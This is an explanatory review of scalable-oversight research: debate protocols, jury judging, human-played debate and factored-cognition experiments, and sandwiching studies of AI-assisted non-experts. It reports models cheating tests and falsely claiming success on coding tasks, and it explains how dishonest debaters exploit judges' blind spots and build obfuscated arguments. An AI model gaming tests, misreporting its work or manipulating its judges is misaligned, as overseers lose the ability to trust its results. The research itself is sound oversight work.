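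Reviewers can reach a wrong conclusion when they combine papers, even if each paper is correct. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a new model is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, that error may undermine all ten, so together they might provide little more evidence than one.

Human researchers make mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and later experiments corrected this. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because wrongly judging a very capable system to be safe could lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error.

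Their argument is a prediction about future research, and they do not measure whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI work than in human work. They note that many current failures are fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The experiments by Wen and colleagues make the prediction more plausible, because training in those experiments increased the share of wrong answers that people missed.

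Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test it. One is to use questions that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, so that the experts can supply the correct answers. The other is to have agents work on finished research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ends.

### Treating the human as an oracle

If some human errors are unavoidable, a training method might be designed to tolerate them. Geoffrey Irving discussed how debate could do this in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the AI Security Institute. Irving treats the human judge as an oracle, a device that answers questions and whose inner workings are unknown. In mathematical terms,

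H : X → ΔY

Here X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, if a person answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, their answers follow one such distribution.

A procedure M consults the oracle to settle a large question. It might break the question into a tree of smaller ones and put those at the ends of the branches to people. Running all of M would take far too many human judgements, so the debate checks only small parts of it. But the debate can be no better than the procedure it stands in for, so the basic requirement is that

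M(H) is safe

This must hold for real human judges, who make mistakes. M can deal with random errors by asking the same question several times. But if people answer a question wrongly 90% of the time, repeating it only makes M more confident in the wrong answer. M then has to find different questions that lead to the truth.

That is a lot to ask of M, so UK AISI considers a weaker condition, that people do not make too many errors but nobody knows where the errors are. If μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

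Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

With ε = 0.01, people are wrong about at most 1% of the questions, weighted by how often each comes up.

The proposed protocol lets one debater challenge human answers. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any other. His rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. If humans err on no more than that fraction, Bob can mark exactly the questions they get wrong and correct the answers, so Alice can't win by relying on human mistakes.

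Bob can also replace correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that can survive the loss of any fraction ε. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change 100 answers. Alice wins if most of 300 relevant judgements support her claim. If 270 do, Bob can reduce the number to 170 and she still wins, but if only 240 do, he can reduce it to 140 and she loses, even though the claim may be true. Li and colleagues' penalty for fragile arguments has a similar drawback.

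The hardest problem is choosing μ, the distribution of questions over which human errors are measured. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards unusual questions. If every question they ask comes from that 1%, the judge could be wrong every time, even though the 1% error rate still holds for the questions people normally meet. Measuring errors on the questions that come up in the debates avoids this problem. Researchers can collect those questions by running the trained debaters, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

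In practice, Bob also can't write down a rule covering every possible question. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. The system asks Cliff whether to reject each question and resets him every time, so his answers can't depend on earlier ones. It also asks him about random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. With ε at 1%, he should reject about ten or fewer out of 1,000. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which human judgements to distrust, which could be very hard.

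One reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when the important questions have no answer key. A reply suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams, or raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly. The second method shows how cautious the system can be while still making useful progress, which may differ from how cautious it needs to be.

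The other objection is that the evidence about any one question may be a tiny fraction of everything people could be asked, so Bob could mark all of it as unreliable and stay within his limit. If he chooses his rule after hearing the question, Alice might lose almost every debate about a narrow subject. The protocol would then be safe but of little use, unless researchers can choose μ so that each question has enough independent evidence.

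### Juries with different blind spots

Another way to protect debate is to use several judges. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026), a talk by a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, raises the concern that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. It proposes debate by jury as a partial remedy, which works if jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share biases, a jury can do worse than one judge, just as a majority vote does worse than a single rater when each rater is usually wrong.

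To estimate how much protection a jury might give, suppose each juror is always wrong about a random 10% of claims, chosen independently for each juror. The majority vote of seven jurors is then wrong about only 0.27% of claims. But a dishonest debater can search through several claims that would each win the argument and raise one that the judges will get wrong. The table gives the chance that at least one of the claims searched is one the judges will get wrong.

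| Claims the debater can choose from | One judge | Jury of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 88% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 93% |

The jury helps a great deal when the debater has few options but very little when it has many. According to Carro and colleagues, a related paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata emphasizes this worst case, in which a debater searches for any claim it can reach. A jury's average accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists judge hacking.

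The calculation also assumes that blind spots are independent. If half of each juror's blind spots are common to all jurors, every jury will be wrong about at least 5% of claims. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that researchers have long tried to extend Condorcet's guarantee for majority votes to cases where voters influence one another or share information.

When a jury's verdict is the training reward, the jury is in effect a new judge with its own errors, and the model can learn which mistakes most jurors share. Drawing new jurors for every debate prevents the model from learning the habits of individuals, but the model can still learn the errors common to the whole pool.

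There is little direct evidence so far. In a first test by Carro and colleagues, panels made of copies of one AI model preserved the majority's mistake, and larger panels did not help, as Voudouris predicted. However, the debaters in this test argued for assigned claims and could not search for weak spots. Different AI models may also share most of their errors. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge.

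A better way to combine scores can protect a jury from a few very bad members. *RoPoLL* shows that one corrupted judge can pull an ordinary average arbitrarily far from the truth if scores have no limit. It replaces the average with an estimate that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. The median works similarly. If four judges give scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 and a fifth gives 1,000, the average is about 205 but the median is 6. Neither method helps if most judges favour a confident tone.

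Varied juries therefore help only if their members make different mistakes, and choosing people of different ages or nationalities does not guarantee that. To check this, a developer would have to test possible jurors on questions with known answers, preferably after letting an AI search for claims that fool them.

### Open questions about human error

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The others are disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. They argue that researchers have studied the human side of training surprisingly little.

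AISI's research agenda turns the problem of systematic error into eight questions. It assumes that a model knows more than its raters, that people could in principle discover whether its outputs are good or bad, and that any AI assistants are weaker than the model. The task is then to design a process that still rewards good outputs.

Besides asking about weighting ratings by confidence, the agenda asks whether pooling several raters' judgements, or letting raters discuss their preferences first, leads to better-aligned models. It also asks whether giving raters more time for each judgement is worth collecting fewer ratings. In theory, people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or so hard that more thought won't help, and spend their time on the cases in between. Nobody knows whether raters of AI outputs do this.

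Discussion could make raters' judgements more or less accurate. One rater may point out a mistake that the others missed, but a group may also talk its only well-informed member out of the right answer.

People often judge human experts by their tone and confidence. AISI asks whether AI models show similar signs of trustworthiness that raters could use, perhaps in the models' internal activity. Such signs would be useful for checking a finished model, but including them in the reward would be risky because the model could learn to produce them without being accurate.

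The agenda also covers which questions raters should put to a strong model, whether people ignore weak AI assistants or follow them too closely, and whether people can tell which side is right when one copy of a model criticises another. In each case, a good experiment would measure how accurate the judgements are and then train a model on them, because a process that makes raters more accurate on today's answers may still have errors that a model can learn to exploit.

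## Experiments in which people play the part of the AI

One way to find the weaknesses in a training method before any model can exploit them is to have a person play the model. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed this for debate, with two people arguing, a third judging, and no machine learning. Designers of computer systems use a similar method called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person produces the replies of a machine that nobody has built yet. In Irving and Askell's version, the participants know they are dealing with people.

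### What a human debate can test

The proposal rests on a hypothesis about optimal play, in which both debaters give the arguments most likely to convince the judge. Irving and Askell hope that such play will produce true and useful answers. An experiment with people can test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge.

The winning strategy in a debate is hard to identify. If researchers pick debaters at random and the honest side wins 80% of the time, the dishonest debaters may be beginners who, after a hundred games, might discover a trick that nearly always works. Irving and Askell suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often, but there could be a better dishonest strategy that nobody has found.

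The result also depends on the judge's ability, which Irving and Askell suspected must be above some threshold for debate to work. In a 2018 talk, Askell said debate could make good judges better and bad ones worse over time. A judge who drops a bias gives better feedback in later rounds, while one who gives in to appeals to prejudice teaches the debaters to make more of them. The threshold may not be sharp, and may be much higher for some questions than others.

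If ordinary people don't judge debates well enough, developers could look for exceptional judges. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs, known as "superforecasters", who predicted world events better than many professionals. They stayed accurate for years and did better still in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit lasted at least a year or two. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges" of debate in the same way.

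Selecting good judges requires a way to recognise them. Researchers could compare each person's verdicts with those of other judges, recognised experts, or people who had more time to think. They would first have to use questions with known answers to check that this comparison identifies good judges. They would also need to know whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, since an advanced AI will raise arguments that no judge has practised on. Irving and Askell did not assume that a good way to select judges exists.

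### Choosing a question to debate

Irving and Askell list nine requirements for a good task, most of which guard against a misleading result. Researchers must know the right answer, or they can't tell which side should have won. They also need enough questions, debaters and judges to rule out chance.

In a debate experiment, the question must be hard for the judge. If the false answer is implausible, the honest debater will win even with a poor judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, because otherwise the judge could answer without them. A complete proof of the right answer must also be too long for the debate, because if one debater could write it all out, the experiment would not test the exchange of arguments.

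The judge needs to be able to check some of the facts. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin toss that only the debaters see. If one says heads and the other says tails, the judge can't tell from their arguments who is right.

In these experiments, honest players must not win just because people are bad at hiding lies. A human liar may look away or take longer to reply, but an AI would not give itself away like this. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these signs.

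Irving and Askell would also like realistic questions, including some that are likely to trigger a known bias in judges. In one experiment, employers replied less often to CVs with African American-sounding names. Researchers could have people debate such CVs and see whether judges abandon the bias once a debater exposes it. They could measure the bias without knowing which applicants deserve an interview, because the answer should not depend on the name.

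No single task is likely to meet all nine requirements. For example, experts can debate realistic questions, but they are expensive to recruit, and most have practised explaining the truth rather than inventing consistent lies.

### Holidays, pixels and quantum computers

Irving and Askell use the choice between Alaska and Bali to explain why one short debate can stand for many. Suppose the debater for Alaska objects that Bali is too hot, instead of raising the problem of passports. The debater for Bali replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and loses to the reply "It's January." A skilled debater would choose the most promising objection, so if Alaska loses the argument about passports, it would probably have lost the one about heat too. This reasoning fails if debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will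 win.

OpenAI's first human debates were about pictures. When Irving and colleagues introduced debate in May 2018, they also released a web interface for trying it. In the prototype game that Irving and Askell describe, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge sees only a blank screen on which the debaters draw rectangles. At the end, each debater can reveal one pixel of the photograph, which is the only information the judge can be sure is true.

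In their example, the honest debater outlines a dog's long, floppy ear. The liar outlines a small part of it and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater objects that the cat's head would then be where there are only bricks. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but the rectangle where that edge should be is all one colour. The liar resigns. Each reply narrows the disagreement to a smaller part of the picture, until a single pixel could settle it.

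The honest side won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could catch a lying person in ways that might not work on a trained AI. For example, a judge could give each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest debater would only have to describe the picture, while a person inventing a different one would soon struggle.

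The researchers then tried questions from theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. The first debate asked whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The debaters wrote a transcript with little input from a layperson, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson who had been in the room believed the dishonest debater, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater could easily have corrected but did not know about.

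In the second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and all their other statements could be lies.

The honest debater pressed the liar to say exactly what one step of the algorithm does. The liar said that it subtracts a small amount from one number, called an amplitude, and adds it to another. The honest debater then quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must sum to 1, and pointed out that each probability is the square of an amplitude. For example, the squares of the amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 sum to 1. If the step moves 0.06 from the second amplitude to the first, they become 0.66 and 0.74,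 whose squares sum to only 0.98. The liar answered that a measurement after each step corrects the total, but the contradiction arises before the measurement.

A judge who knows no quantum mechanics can check that sum, and all the judges identified the honest debater. However, Irving and Askell present this single debate as an illustration rather than as data.

### Splitting a problem among people who can't see all of it

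Iterated amplification depends on people being able to break hard questions into easier ones. Ought tested this under the name factored cognition, which means solving a problem in pieces so small that each person needs little time or background.

Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each. In most of them, people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant usually had 90 seconds to work on a piece of the problem and could pass smaller questions to others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. The time limit also made the work frantic. Ought decided it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters.

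*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a second experiment. They recruited 103 programmers to work on 40 mathematical programming puzzles, each of which would take one player 20 to 90 minutes. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. In 48 hours of work, the players solved four of the puzzles. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people failed to remove a one-line bug.

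One player recalled that some problems came with a ten-page document, which could take the full ten minutes to read. The work went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Many players were new to the format, and some might not have solved the puzzles alone, so Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion about whether such work can be split up.

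Ought then switched from splitting up the work to splitting up the checking, which is often easier. In the game described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), two experts read a music review and give different answers to a question about it. One expert is honest and the other tries to trick the judge, who has to choose between the answers. The judge can read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, and can ask the experts up to six further questions. Each of those also gets two competing answers, and a new judge chooses between them in the same way. The experts can lie about anything except what the text says and where it says it.

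These chains of questions grew very long. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, and produced no answer. Ought later had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. It found that people did not develop good strategies just by playing to win, and that each task needed several people to guard against simple mistakes. It did not manage to show that the honest expert wins reliably.

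*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the next experiment, which was simpler. Staff members read film reviews and wrote clearly true or clearly false claims about them. They supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second person chose quotations to rebut it. Participants then judged single steps of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

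| What the participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the passing scores after seeing the data. With other passing scores, accuracy in the last row fell as low as 55%. The difference between the last two rows is also too small to show that splitting the argument further helped.

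Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and some false claims were hard to rebut. One was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" as an insult to immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, but the person writing the rebuttal could show only short quotations and could not explain the context.

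Requiring every step to pass also makes long arguments more likely to be rejected even when they are sound. If judges wrongly reject 10% of valid steps, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 20 steps passes 12% of the time.

### Ambiguous words and cross-examination

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano led the most thorough of these early experiments at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. They used short physics puzzles with surprising answers. For example, does the water level change when an ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts in a glass of water? (It stays the same.) They wanted rules under which judges would find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

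Free-form debates fell well short of this, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions by pretending not to understand them. They also described the problem misleadingly, then supported their description with true statements. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater broke an answer into smaller claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The judge had to decide only the last, very narrow dispute.

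This exposed a problem with ambiguous wording. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two claims:

1. There are three primes between 0 and 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.

The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first claim, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Each answer sounds fine, and a judge who sees only one of them won't notice that the debater has counted 5 twice. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the phrase "the iceberg" only sometimes included the air inside it.

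Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. In the example, the honest debater asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which claim is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says no, the second claim is false. If it says yes, both claims can be true, but together they don't show that there are five different primes. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

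*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that cross-examination in theory extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Like the original proof, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Researchers can't save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team suggested two substitutes. If an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters can return to the original claim, agree on its meaning and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that claim can answer in the debater's place. The team thought cross-examination helped, but based this on their own practice debates, not a statistical comparison.

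### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to commit to an argument, but that doesn't help if neither debater knows where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

To see how it works, suppose a debater wants to defend the false answer that the water rises when the ice cube melts. The debater picks a statement that neither side can check and makes two claims:

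1. The number of molecules in the ice is even.
2. If the number of molecules is even, the water rises.

Together, the claims imply that the water rises, so at least one must be false. The first is false if the number is odd, and the second is false if it is even. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) The honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't say which.

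The dishonest debater can then support each claim with two more, using another unknown fact, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

A judge would be suspicious of an argument about counting molecules, but OpenAI's debaters found they could apparently build the same type of argument from relevant, plausible physics for every puzzle they had been studying. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Because honest arguments can also be long and complicated, the dishonest debater can say the same about them.

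Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that debate may be trustworthy only when an argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter. They believed many important decisions can't be justified this way, partly because experts often rely on intuitions from long experience that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because it may break a question into parts that the model can't answer.

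*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, so he doesn't need to know where the mistake is. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she doesn't know where the mistake is either, she has no reliable way to beat his estimates.

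The method is useful only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't reverse it. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance is 90%. Few people could tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. When the conclusion isn't stable, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but the debate may fail to confirm true ones.

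### Would a trained AI lie better?

Irving and Askell worried most that a method would work in experiments with people but later fail with AI. Human debaters may be worse at lying than at telling the truth, because they dislike lying or have had little practice. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, played nearly five million games during training, according to Askell. Nobody can practise lying that much, so an honest debater's win over a human liar is weak evidence that honesty would also win against a trained AI liar.

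If a person can already fool the judge, a more skilled AI probably can too, so Irving and Askell expect negative results to be easier to believe than positive ones. Finding a failure early also leaves more time to try another method. They also hope that comparisons will carry over to AI debaters better than absolute scores. A 90% success rate with human debaters may not hold with AI, but rules that make lying harder for people could also make it harder for AI.

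Still, a failure counts against a method only if the method caused it. The honest debater in the P and BPP debate lost because of a misunderstanding that more questions from the judge could have cleared up. The relay players may have failed because they were inexperienced. Methods that rely on copying a debater may work better with AI than with people. Of the failures in the three kinds of experiment, obfuscated arguments are the most convincing evidence against a method, because they follow a general recipe that an AI could learn and that doesn't depend on one person's skill.

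At least one method that worked with people playing the AI has failed with a real model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that in a 2023 study, debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. This was probably because GPT-4 argued too poorly, which is the opposite of what Irving and Askell feared. Much stronger models now exist.

### The human experiments still missing

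In its research agenda, AISI asks for three more experiments of this kind. The first would test whether the benefit of cross-examination holds up in a careful study with people. The second would measure how well prover-estimator debate works with human participants. The third would measure how much an oversight protocol's results change when its inputs change slightly.

Neither of the first two appears to have been published by December 2026. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question AI debaters over three rounds, but the debaters could see the whole discussion when they answered and could adapt their meaning to fit it. Carro and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and several ways of combining judges' votes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) discusses prover-estimator debate only as theory. AISI's Alignment Project, which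 published the agenda, has since awarded its first 60 grants (AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*), so more experiments may follow.

AISI knew of no earlier work on the third question. In a simple experiment, researchers would show judges two transcripts of the same debate, identical except for one slightly reworded claim, and count how often the verdict changes. They would also have to show some judges the same transcript twice. If judges of debates are as inconsistent as the people who repeated chatbot comparisons after three days, about a third of verdicts would change even if the wording made no difference.

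## Non-experts checking a model's answers with AI help

Once chatbots could hold a useful conversation, researchers no longer needed people to play the AI. They could instead test whether participants could reach the right answers with help from a real model that had more knowledge than the participants but made mistakes.

### How sandwiching works

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which a model does a task better than a group of non-experts but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts grade the result.

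Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from outdated studies and bad advice on social media. The non-experts would have to get sound advice out of it without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. In a sandwiching experiment, doctors can then grade the result. Anyone overseeing a system more capable than every human expert would be in a similar position to the non-experts, but with nobody able to grade the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by the gap between the model's behaviour under non-expert supervision and its behaviour under expert supervision.

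The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, before the experts correct anything. Researchers would then have some reason to trust the same methods on tasks that no expert can grade.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and the questions had known answers, so no experts were needed. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects from the MMLU test. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 questions with help from a chatbot and then a different 100 alone.

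| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tests, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result, which closed roughly 40% of the gap to the experts. Some participants asked the chatbot for specific facts before asking the full question, or asked whether each option was true and reset the conversation in between. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations that they could look up in the story.

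The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each of the two groups of five, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and so did not need the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in real oversight, though their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the task.

Help from the model also made people too confident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the participants' pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

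### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of these conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On MMLU, longer conversations were followed by worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they did best when they did not consult the model at all. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY. If careful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might have led to better answers on MMLU too.

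Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would not have worked on QuALITY, because nobody knew the story in advance.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole gain on MMLU. Each question had four options, so a score of 57.2% is what people would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they instead copied the model on the other 57%, and the model was right 57.2% of the time, they would score

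0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

or about 76%, almost exactly what they did score. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. Long conversations may also just be a sign of difficult questions, so the transcripts can't prove what participants were doing.

The strategy gets less useful as models improve. Suppose a person trusts their own answer on a share k of the questions, is right on a share c of those, and copies the model on the rest. If the model's accuracy is m throughout, the pair's accuracy is kc + (1 − k)m, and its lead over the model alone is

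k(c − m)

In the MMLU example, k is 0.43 and c is 1, so the lead is 18 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the lead shrinks to 2 points. If people are right on only 90% of the questions they feel sure about, they make that model's answers slightly worse.

### Questioning a chatbot about law and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions people could rarely answer from their own knowledge. They asked 192 people on Prolific about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language few people know. Each person answered four questions with two options each, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

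The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% |
| People with the model and arguments for both sides | 73% |

People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model. Those who also read both arguments did not do significantly worse, but the difference between the two groups could be chance. A longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

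Details in the longer version also show that the assisted participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they gave the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 that it got right, so they would have scored higher by always accepting the model's answer.

Participants contributed little to 20 of the 72 successes, because the chatbot supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when asked directly. In 40 others, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong, whether it is lying or mistaken.

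### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the main experiment, participants had more time, better pay and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The subjects were the same as before, except that the medical questions were about surgery. For each question:

1. The participant gave a probability for each of two answers.
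2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

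The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 75% for GPT-4 alone. The variation between participants was small enough to rule out a benefit of much more than one percentage point on these questions. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who received $15 for each correct answer and had more freedom over how long to spend.

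Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. In their notes, participants often treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

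People can reasonably become more confident in an answer after finding no mistake in it, but only up to a point. Suppose a model is right on 750 of 1,000 questions, and people researching its answers find 100 of its 250 mistakes. Of the remaining 900 answers, 750 are right, so confidence in them should rise from 75% to 83%. Confidence in the 100 exposed mistakes should fall to zero, so average confidence across all 250 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests people found few of the mistakes and gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model. However, only 12 questions had wrong answers, and online sources may have been unusually misleading about some of them.

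Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also scored 73% overall, but their individual scores varied far more. Two got about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. The group is too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. But seeing the model's answer may have moved both the best and the worst participants closer to the model's own accuracy.

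Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help, on questions with only two possible answers, and write that these null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Results might be better with stronger methods, expert judges, or questions that are easier to check. Some participants may also have made little effort.

### Why deference looks like oversight

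A judge who accepts everything a model says has the same accuracy as the model. If the model is usually right, the judge will look competent without having checked anything.

To see when checking pays, let m be the model's accuracy on questions with two options. Let d be the share of its wrong answers that a judge catches, and f the share of its right answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge's accuracy is then

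m(1 − f) + (1 − m)d

which is higher than the model's only if (1 − m)d > mf. In the preliminary experiment, d was about 38% and f about 18%. With those rates, people can improve on a model only if it is right less than about 68% of the time, and theirs was right 75% of the time.

The table compares a judge who accepts every answer with a better judge, who rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

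| Model's accuracy | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |

At 90%, the two judges score almost the same, and at 99% the judge who never checks anything scores higher. The difference becomes obvious only when the model starts to fail, perhaps because the subject is unfamiliar or the model is deliberately misleading people. By then a developer may have relied on the wrong judge for a long time.

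People can also score well on measures of confidence by deferring to the model. In the preliminary experiment, people who had not read arguments for both sides gave better-calibrated probabilities than those who had. Recchia and colleagues explain that the people who had not read both sides trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

Deferring to the model is even less useful in training. If a judge approves every answer, good and bad answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing, so a judge helps only by noticing when the model is wrong.

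### When people have something to check

AI help has worked better when it points people to something they can verify. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws than people without them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to find mistakes in code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. A programmer can check this kind of critique by testing whether the bug it points to is real.

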